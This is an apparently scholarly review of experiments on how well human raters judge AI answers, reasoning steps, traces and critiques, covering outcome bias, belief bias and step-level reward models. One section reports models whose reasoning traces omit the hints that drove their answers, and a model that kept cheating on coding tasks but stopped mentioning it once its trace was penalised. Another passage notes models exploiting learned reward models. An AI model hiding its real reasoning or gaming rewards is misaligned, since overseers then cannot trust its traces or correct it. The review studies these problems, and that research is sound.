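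The researchers also ran a version of the outsider test, in which each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had made them. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films on the same correlation scale. They had no bonus to earn, so greater effort is unlikely to explain their advantage. They might have known things about themselves that observers didn't, such as a lifelong dislike of small rooms. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

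People were less accurate about their method of choosing than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used and which they hadn't, compared with 17% expected by chance. Accuracy varied widely between people. It depended partly on which method they had used and how well they had understood the questions, but such factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had. A developer therefore can't identify raters with good self-knowledge by asking them how much insight they have.

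Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choice, got a much worse result with a similar task. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave the top rank to the attribute that mattered most in their choices. With nine attributes, random answers would match about 11% of the time. But each participant made only 27 choices, too few to estimate nine weights well, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices. Many of the mismatches could therefore come from errors in the fitted weights.

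Perhaps the most important difference between the homes experiment and the stockings experiment is that the table listed everything that could matter about a home. The instructions also told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of influences that aren't spelled out. A rater may well know how much they care about accuracy compared with clarity if the rating form mentions both, but they are much less likely to know that they favour whichever answer they read last.

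Developers can detect that sort of bias without asking anyone, by swapping the order of the answers and seeing whether the ratings change. They can learn from the fitted weights how raters judge, but not how raters would want to judge. In the example with eight answers, length had the largest weight, and only the rater can say whether that was a mistake. Morris and colleagues asked people both how they had chosen and how one should choose, but left the answers to the second question out of their analysis.

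### What a list leaves out

A rater may know their own standards and still forget something when describing them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice omissions from a list. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong into branches. The experiment's tree listed reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the named branches.

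| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | (removed) |
| Starting system | 20% | (removed) | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | (removed) |
| Ignition system | 14% | (removed) | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | (removed) |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | (removed) | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *47%* | *61%* |

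People who saw the first shortened tree should have counted failures caused by the starting system, the ignition and vandalism under "all other problems", raising that category from 8% to 47%. They raised it to only 14%, about a sixth of the needed increase. With the second shortened tree, people made just over a quarter of the needed increase. They spread most of the missing failures across the branches they could see, so the omission also distorted their estimates for the remaining causes.

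Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised their estimate for "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. Asking people to think about what the tree had left out only partly helped. People also judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches.

The participants might reasonably have trusted the researchers, as experts, to list everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this by varying how believable the story behind the tree was. People did have clear ideas of what a credible tree looks like, but this explained none of the shortfall. The shortfall came mainly from availability, meaning that people judged by the causes that came to mind, and most of the missing ones didn't. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse.

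People can make the same mistake with a list of standards for judging answers. Someone who reads the list "accurate, clear, polite" may feel that it covers nearly everything, and notice that "safe to act on" is missing only when an answer recommends a dangerous dose. This may be one cause of criteria drift, in which evaluators change their standards as they grade actual cases.

### General questions and particular cases

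The fault-tree participants all answered general questions, with longer or shorter lists to remind them. Nichols and Knobe compared a general question with a particular case in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked some participants whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible.

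If nobody in that universe can be responsible, neither can Bill, so many people would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions. A system that learned from the general answer would apply it to Bill and reach a verdict most people reject. But the experiment doesn't show which answer is mistaken. Nichols and Knobe leaned towards the view that strong emotion distorts people's judgement of Bill. In a second experiment, they used two other particular cases in the same universe, and 64% of participants held a rapist fully responsible but only 23% held a tax cheat fully responsible. If they are right about emotion, the general question gets the better answer, which is the opposite of what Shah's objection would suggest.

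Later work weakened that account. Feltz and Cova combined the results of many such experiments in 2014 and found that emotion had only a small effect. Nahmias and Murray had already found that many people misread the description of the universe. They thought it meant that what people want and decide makes no difference to what they do, but it states only that earlier events cause people's wants and decisions. This misreading was more common with the general question. It is hard to misread Bill's story this way, because he plans the fire and the plan works. If this is right, particular cases help people understand the question, which is slightly different from reminding them of something they had forgotten.

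The general principles people endorse can also depend on which cases they have just seen. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral puzzles to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. In one pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in the second version, pushes one person into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the person, and philosophers often justify this with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.

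All the groups judged the cases differently depending on which came first, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. At the end, participants said whether they accepted the general principles behind the cases. The order of the cases substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed, although they must have met both the principles and the puzzles many times before. They may have looked for a principle to fit the judgements they had just made.

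In 2015 the same researchers again found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected their judgements of them. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among participants who claimed expertise on the issue or who already had a stable opinion about it. The evidence for an order effect on general principles comes mainly from the 2012 study, so that finding is less secure.

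These results complicate an obvious remedy for forgetfulness, which is to show raters cases before asking for their general advice. The cases will remind them of things they would have missed, but the choice and order of cases may also shape the advice. A developer could at least show different raters the same cases in different orders and distrust any advice that depends on the order.

### Rules that beat their authors

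In many practical tasks, people don't judge better when they have a case in front of them, contrary to the assumption behind Shah's objection. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that simple formulas predict outcomes better than human judges who have the same information. This is true even when a formula is fitted only to the judge's own predictions and not to the outcomes, probably because the formula applies the judge's weights the same way every time, while the judge gets tired or distracted.

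In 1979 Dawes went further and brought together five comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. "Improper" means that nobody had worked out the best weights. In some of the formulas the weights were random, and in others all the cues counted equally. People had chosen only which cues to include and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

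| What people predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
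| The value of artificial shapes, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Weighting the cues equally gave more accurate predictions than the judges did in every task, and for teachers' ratings the correlation was more than twice as high. Deciding which cues matter, and in which direction, is a general judgement about how to judge cases, so it is close to level-2 feedback. In these tasks, relying on that general judgement predicted outcomes better than judging case by case.

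A small calculation shows why rough weights do so well. Suppose an answer's real worth is three parts accuracy, two parts clarity and one part brevity, and that these vary independently and by the same amount. The correlation between real worth and a rule that counts all three equally is then

(3×1 + 2×1 + 1×1) / (√(3² + 2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1² + 1²)) = 6 / (√14 × √3) ≈ 0.93

A rule with the weights in reverse order, 1, 2 and 3, still reaches 0.71, while a rule with the right weights for clarity and brevity but none for accuracy reaches only 0.60. Leaving out the most important cue therefore does more damage than reversing the weights. If answers in training are similar, raters' trouble in stating their weights matters less than the stockbrokers' 0.34 suggests, and the omissions in the fault-tree experiment matter more.

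Dawes's results come from favourable conditions. The outcomes were measurable, and the cues were already numbers with a consistent meaning, so a higher test score was always a better sign. The people who chose the cues could draw on long experience of similar cases. Some of these advantages are often missing when people judge an AI model's answers, and there may be no agreed outcome for comparing the rule with the rater.

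Simple rules also fail when something unusual happens. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example was a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg will predict better than the formula. Such cases are rare in a sample of graduate students, so they hardly affect the averages, but a wrong prediction may matter a great deal to the student concerned.

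### What comes to mind

Shah suspected that people thinking in general terms miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. The fault-tree experiment gives good support to the claim that they miss considerations. People shown an incomplete tree overlooked whole categories of familiar problems, and even mechanics made up only about half the shortfall. But people who saw the full tree were also thinking in general terms, and they gave the omitted causes appropriate weight because the diagram listed them. The problem may therefore be the lack of a reminder more than abstraction itself. Either a particular case or a good checklist can serve as a reminder.

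The second half holds for some considerations but not others. A tenant who sees a contract with half its clauses missing will notice the problem at once, because it is there on the page. The shoppers had the stockings in front of them and still didn't notice the effect of position. No single choice could have revealed it, since some shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. A rater's own biases also tend to show only across many judgements, so a general description of the pattern, perhaps drawn from the rater's own fitted weights, is more likely to expose them than another case.

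None of these experiments tested Shah's claim directly either. A direct test would mean having people write general advice, applying it to new cases, and comparing the results with what the same people say about each case. Dawes's comparisons come closest, and the general rule did better in them, but they covered familiar kinds of cases, whereas Shah was worried about cases the adviser never thought of. Over a hundred letters, the tenant's advice to keep the purpose and trim the wording might well do better than the tenant's own hurried marks, but it would still ruin a tenancy agreement, which the tenant didn't have in mind when giving the advice.

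## Experiments on judging a line of reasoning

People who rate a particular piece of reasoning don't have to imagine the case, as they do when they give general advice. But they usually know its conclusion, or have an opinion about it, and have to keep that out of their judgement. If they can't, a developer who asks for process-level feedback will still partly get object-level feedback.

### Knowing how it turned out

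Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the true effect is probably larger.

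Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students might have suspected that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. Another experiment ruled this out by using a fair roulette wheel. In it, a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. People knew everything he had known, but on a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

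In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let another student choose for them in a card game that paid $20 for a red card. In one version, the other student drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was sensible after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many more. The students mostly ignored this. When the other student had won both times, 13 of 29 became more willing and 1 became less willing. When the other student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Across all versions, only one of the people whose willingness followed the result gave the result as a reason, so a developer reading their explanations would have found almost no sign of the bias.

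*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count, and rated its importance at about 4.3 out of 5. Only 44 thought it shouldn't, and they still rated decisions higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will try to judge the reasoning alone, or that those who try will succeed.

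Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient came to harm. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The size of the effect seems to depend on what reviewers have to judge. When more than 300 doctors considered referral decisions in malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on their answers, but changing how the patient had presented had a large effect.

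Outcomes can also be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. In arithmetic the inference is stronger, because a wrong answer proves that at least one step was wrong. A correct answer doesn't prove that every step was right, though, and under uncertainty a good decision will sometimes end badly.

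Over thousands of ratings, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, leaving a reward for how often a way of working succeeds, which object-level feedback already measures. Suppose an AI agent deletes old files without making a backup, which does harm one time in 200. Raters who go by outcomes will condemn the missing backup in that one case and let it pass in most of the others, so a reward model will treat the habit as nearly harmless. Developers want process-level feedback to catch such habits before they do harm.

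PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises hospitals to hide the outcome from people who review possible mistakes and to have an independent panel assess the process of care step by step. Developers could likewise show raters a reasoning trace without the final answer or anything that happened afterwards.

### Already agreeing with the conclusion

Raters can still have views about the conclusion when the outcome is hidden. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students to assume that some statements were true and judge whether a conclusion followed from them. One pair of statements was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not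 cigarettes, because cigarettes could be the only addictive things. Most people doubt the first conclusion, even though it follows, and believe the second.

The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument in the three experiments.

| Argument | Conclusion | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
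| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students could reason, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones. But they were much less critical of a bad argument when they believed its conclusion. This belief bias does the most harm where developers need process-level feedback, because checking the answer can't catch an invalid argument for a true conclusion. The students rejected such arguments only 8%, 34% and 33% of the time in the three experiments. In the third, Evans and colleagues told them twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, but the bias persisted.

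Many of the students also explained their decisions aloud. In the second experiment, 25 students mentioned both of the relevant statements when they discussed a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them correctly accepted it. Of the 23 who didn't mention both, only 5 accepted it. However, 17 students mentioned both statements when discussing an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, and 13 of them wrongly accepted it. Evans and colleagues suspected that some of the explanations were rationalisations of a decision the student had already made. A rater may therefore cite the right steps without having tested them.

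The order in which people read an argument may affect how well they judge it. Lambell, Evans and Handley note in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that students who referred to the conclusion first were most influenced by belief, while those who started from the premises reasoned better. This doesn't prove that the order helps, because better reasoners might prefer to start with the premises. Still, a developer could easily reveal the steps before the conclusion.

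### One step at a time

A more thorough remedy is to show each judge a single step and hide the rest of the argument. Ought (2020), a nonprofit research organisation, tried this with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. Someone who had read a review made a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another reader added quotations that counted against each step. The judges, who hadn't read the review, each saw one step, such as a small claim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four judges assessed each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

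The judges had little prior belief about the claims. When they saw only the main claims, without arguments, they guessed right on 20 of 51. With the fullest arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. It was therefore right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

That 69% is on the high side, because Ought chose the settings, such as how much weight to give the most sceptical judges, after seeing the data. The same kind of fitting produced 55% accuracy for bare claims, where the judges could only guess. With other settings, accuracy on the fullest arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe whatever they were reading, so their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims.

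Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted in one of the settings. In eight of them, the judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The evidence showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but the reviewer was thinking of its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Nobody could point this out to the judges, because the opposing side could use only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Participants in the fault-tree experiment overlooked omissions when they thought in general terms, but Ought's judges did so even with a concrete case in front of them. This weakens the idea that people see what matters once they have an example.

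Requiring every step to pass also becomes very strict as arguments get longer. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A sound argument of four steps then passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one of 40 steps passes 1.5% of the time. To pass 90% of sound 40-step arguments, the judges would have to pass about 99.7% of sound steps. Reasoning traces can be much longer than 40 steps, so this method needs judges who almost never reject a sound step.

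### Labels for steps and for answers

Step-by-step judgement is easier to test in mathematics, because people agree more about what a correct step is and a program can check the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on school arithmetic. It measured how often a model's answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a bad step.

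| How the model learned | How it picked from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Bad step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for correct answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
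| Copying human solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from people's reasoning barely changed the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced bad reasoning behind correct ones. Most of that reduction came from copying human solutions. Human labels on steps added little to what a reward model could learn from answers alone. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that a reward model trained only on answer labels gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels. They caution that this may be specific to this set of problems.

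The measurements of bad steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the model in the first row, at least one of two raters found a mistake in 31.7% of the solutions with correct answers, but both did in only 7.9%. The 19.8% in the table is the average of these two figures. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the training labels because some raters agreed poorly with others and some problems were ambiguous. If people disagree this much about school arithmetic, their labels for harder reasoning will need a lot of checking.

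*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder, competition-style problems and collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Raters could mark a step as neutral if it was technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. A reward model trained on these labels then selected the best of many solutions to each test problem, and the selected solution had the correct answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

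This is good evidence that people's judgements of single steps are accurate enough to train on, at least in mathematics. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and step labels again did clearly better. The labels in this comparison came from their large reward model, because human labels would have been too expensive. They scored every method by final answers, so the results show that step labels help to find correct answers, but are weaker evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

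In both projects, the raters could see the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues gave them a full reference solution, and the labelling screen that Lightman and colleagues used showed the answer beside the problem. Seeing the answer makes mistakes easier to find, but outcome bias could also make raters lenient towards a weak step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake also depended partly on the outcome. A step counted as one if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. A developer could measure how seeing the answer affects labels by hiding it from half the raters and comparing the two groups.

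### Training without step labels

Developers generally did not go on to collect ever more human step labels. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it published in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and nobody judged the reasoning in between. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its earlier work and reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started from example traces that people had corrected, and added a reward for keeping to one language. In the last stage, the reward came from fixed rules in mathematics, coding and logic, and from learned reward models elsewhere.

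DeepSeek's report on R1 lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from AI models weren't good enough and people can't label steps on the scale required. Finally, a model trained against a learned reward model will find ways to get high scores without reasoning well, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek did find step-level reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

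Only one of these reasons is about the quality of human judgement, and it concerns the cost of the labels more than their accuracy. Later in 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning with the proof verifier that Shao and colleagues trained on mathematicians' scores. A program can't check a written proof by its final answer, so a person or a model has to judge the argument. The verifier judges whole proofs, which avoids dividing them into steps.

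Work in 2026 has tried to get step labels from programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that a model can exploit a learned judge of steps just as it can exploit a learned judge of answers. It instead has the model build a solution from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each step against those types. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a judge for mathematical proofs trained on labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each step of an ordinary written proof is translated into Lean and labeled correct if the translation passes the check.

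Programs apply their rules consistently, but people choose the rules, and that choice affects which steps count as wrong. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation refers to this fact in a form that Lean doesn't accept, so the sound step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

Standards differ on whether a step that is true but not justified counts as an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step as the error. ProcessBench, a common test set, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. Over three stages of training, the judge put the error earlier than ProcessBench did in 158, then 236, then 379 cases. The researchers think the difference in standards explains most of these cases, though they haven't tested it. If they are right, the judge was improving by *LeanPRM*'s standard while appearing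 to get worse by ProcessBench's. Choosing between the standards is a level-2 judgement that no proof checker can make.

Outside mathematics, even what counts as a good step can be unclear. *PRO-Step* (2026) concerns models that search for documents before they answer a question. An AI model labelled each step, and the researchers labelled 50 of the same attempts by hand and agreed with it 84% of the time. In a separate check against a frontier AI model, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. For a reasoning step, the labeller had to decide whether it contributed "new useful information", which the researchers call inherently subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 is imprecise. But it suggests that the 84% came mostly from the easier steps, and that an overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement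 about reasoning.

### Which sentence mattered

People who label steps judge whether each one is right. Some process-level feedback also says what a step did, as in "you got this wrong because you trusted the first document". To give such feedback, people must work out from the trace how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*.

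Levy and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, write traces for 15 school arithmetic problems. They then deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. They removed all randomness from the model's choice of words, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and they kept only the clear cases. A manual check of 200 of its ratings found no mistakes.

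In each question, participants saw the problem and the trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%.

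Background made no detectable difference to accuracy. People with science or technology degrees answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 30% for the others. People familiar with reasoning traces got 29% right, compared with 30% for the others. Those who used AI more often did no better. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and answers that took longer were no more accurate. Participants were not recruited from among specialists who study how language models work, so the results don't rule out that such expertise helps.

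Combining people's answers helped somewhat. The most popular choice was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), where chance would give 12 or 13, so the group had some idea of what mattered. But wide agreement was no sign that readers had understood the trace, because the most popular choice was still right only 40% of the time on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence.

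Participants scored 37.8% on the questions about R1 and 20.9% on those about Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so something in its traces was leading readers to the wrong sentences. Each model had only about 25 questions, so some of the gap may come from the particular questions. Still, the overall score of 29% describes neither model well, and a developer would need to test readers on the model whose reasoning they will judge.

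In one question, R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that mattered was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, R1 went straight on to state the total. Most participants chose a calculation of the discounted price, a sensible guess about what someone might want to check. Careful reading would not reveal that the opening phrase made the difference.

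In another, the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that repeats the figure from the problem, had no effect, presumably because the figure is still in the problem itself. Deleting one sentence at a time will often miss the model's dependence on information that appears twice.

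Participants had to identify which sentence changes a later one, which is different from judging whether a step is valid. Anyone can check that each sprint is 60 metres. The models solved every problem correctly, and the participants never had to look for a mistake. The result therefore doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues' finding that human step labels are useful. Some questions were fairer tests of reading. In one about sheep, the popular choice was a fact that the trace repeated just before the target. Levy and colleagues claim only that readers who can't see how sentences depend on each other can't fully understand how the model reached its answer.

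This casts doubt on a large class of remarks. Suppose the tenant's model writes "I should check what this letter is for" and then shortens the letter well. The tenant praises the check, but the model might have written the same letter without that sentence. Training on the praise would then teach the model to write the sentence, but not necessarily to act on it. Demski wanted people to correct the beliefs that drive a system, such as the belief that reward comes from a button. To do this from a trace, they would need to know which sentences in the trace express such beliefs and which have no effect.

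### Traces that leave out the cause

A trace can also omit what drove the answer. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested this by planting a hint in a question, such as a note that gives a supposedly correct answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint must have influenced it. Models often followed the hint and wrote traces that didn't mention it. A rater could find every step of such a trace plausible and have no way to discover the real cause.

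Feedback on traces can make this worse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training whenever its trace revealed that it planned to cheat on a coding task. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote about it. A trace that leaves something out can still be useful, however. When a task is hard enough that a model needs to write out intermediate results, the trace has to contain at least some of the working.

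Some researchers have also built tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. If these tools become reliable, raters could comment on causes that a trace leaves out. But a translation can read well and still be wrong, in which case a rater who criticises it isn't criticising the model's reasoning. To check a translation, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts.

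## Experiments on critiques of critiques and on debate

A reader of a long reasoning trace may not know where to look, and a critic can help by pointing to the weak step. If the critic writes "line 7 divides by zero", the reader can check line 7 without working through the rest. The reader is then judging the critic's judgement, so this is level 2. It is about as concrete as level 2 gets, and people might do it well even if they give poor general advice.

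### Whether checks get easier to check

Checking a solution is usually easier than producing one. For example, many people can follow a proof they could never have found. Wen and colleagues point out that critiques also have to be produced, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one. They suggest that the same holds at every further level, and compare it to a company where managers assess their subordinates' assessments without going through all the details. If they are right, people could supervise work that is too hard for them to judge directly by judging critiques of it, or critiques of those critiques. Shah, however, expected people to do worse at higher levels.

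The argument works better for some critiques than for others. A reader can check "Line 7 divides by zero" by looking at one line, but can confirm "I found no mistakes" only by checking the whole proof, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. A critic can also report a real but harmless fault and miss a serious one. So a reader can often tell quickly whether a reported fault exists, but not whether the critic found everything that matters.

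Wen and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions, using their chain of answers, critiques and critiques of critiques. Each judge compared two pieces of work from the level below. Judges also read everything from the earlier levels and could side with one, both or neither of the people below them.

A level-3 judge draws on the work of six other people, so the equal-effort vote uses seven pieces of work. These could be seven independent answers; two answers and five critiques; or two answers, two critiques and three critiques of critiques. In each case, the people at the top level vote.

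### Critiques written by people

The participants were 32 Chinese graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Each task had 64 questions, with up to 20 minutes for each. Two of the tasks went up to level 3:

| Level | Mathematics, one judge | Mathematics, equal-effort vote | English, one judge | English, equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
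| 1 | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | (same) | 67.2% | (same) |

Accuracy in mathematics rose by 27 points from level 0 to level 3, but a vote among seven independent answers would have produced most of that gain. The level-3 judges beat the best equal-effort vote by only 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English. With 64 questions in each subject, these margins amount to about two questions each. The level-3 judges got 60 of the 64 mathematics questions right, but with so few questions, their accuracy on similar ones could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%.

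Level 2 has more data because Wen and colleagues also tested Chinese reading, puzzles with figures and questions from the civil service exam. The level-2 judges did at least as well as the best equal-effort vote in all five tasks, but their total advantage was about four questions out of 320, and more than half of it came from mathematics. This is mildly encouraging, though distinguishing a small benefit from none would take far more questions.

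People were also more confident at higher levels and usually no slower, although they had more to read. In English, the average time fell from 18 minutes at level 0 to 14 at level 3. Wen and colleagues take this as further evidence that the task gets easier. However, a judge who sees that everyone so far has chosen B can finish quickly and confidently even if B is wrong.

The judges did more than count the verdicts below them. In mathematics at level 2, they were right 91% of the time, while a simple count would have been right 81% of the time. A count is too easy to beat at level 1 to be a useful comparison, because counting two answers and breaking ties at random is only as accurate as using a single answer.

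Wen and colleagues score only the judges' answers to the original question, so a level-2 judge could ignore both critiques, work from the two answers and still get full marks. The equal-effort vote controls for the amount of work but doesn't rule this out, because the level-0 voters don't read one another's reasoning. Someone who read several worked answers and no critiques might do as well as the level-2 judge, but the experiment didn't test this. The results may therefore show only that people answer more accurately when they have more material to read.

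### Critiques written by AI models

A second set of experiments more closely resembled the supervision of AI systems. The same people worked on harder mathematics and English questions, on which they did worse than the models. Two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and a person made only the final judgement. The table converts the published percentages into the number of questions answered correctly out of 64.

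| Level of the human judge | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model | English, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help) | 28 | 28 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 34 | 44 | 38 | 43 |
| 2 | 36 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| 3 | 35 | 42 | 41 | 46 |

Seeing the model's answers raised scores by 6 to 21 questions. Adding the model's critiques raised them by a total of six questions over the four conditions. The third-order step lowered accuracy in three conditions and raised it in one, for a net loss of one question out of 256. These changes are too small to show that the third-order step does harm, but they give no sign that it helps.

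Much of the first gain came from the models' ability to answer the questions. The larger model got about 63% of the mathematics questions right on its own, so people could have improved a lot just by copying it. They did somewhat better than copying would have. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people at one level were more accurate than the model at the level below, by up to 8.6 points.

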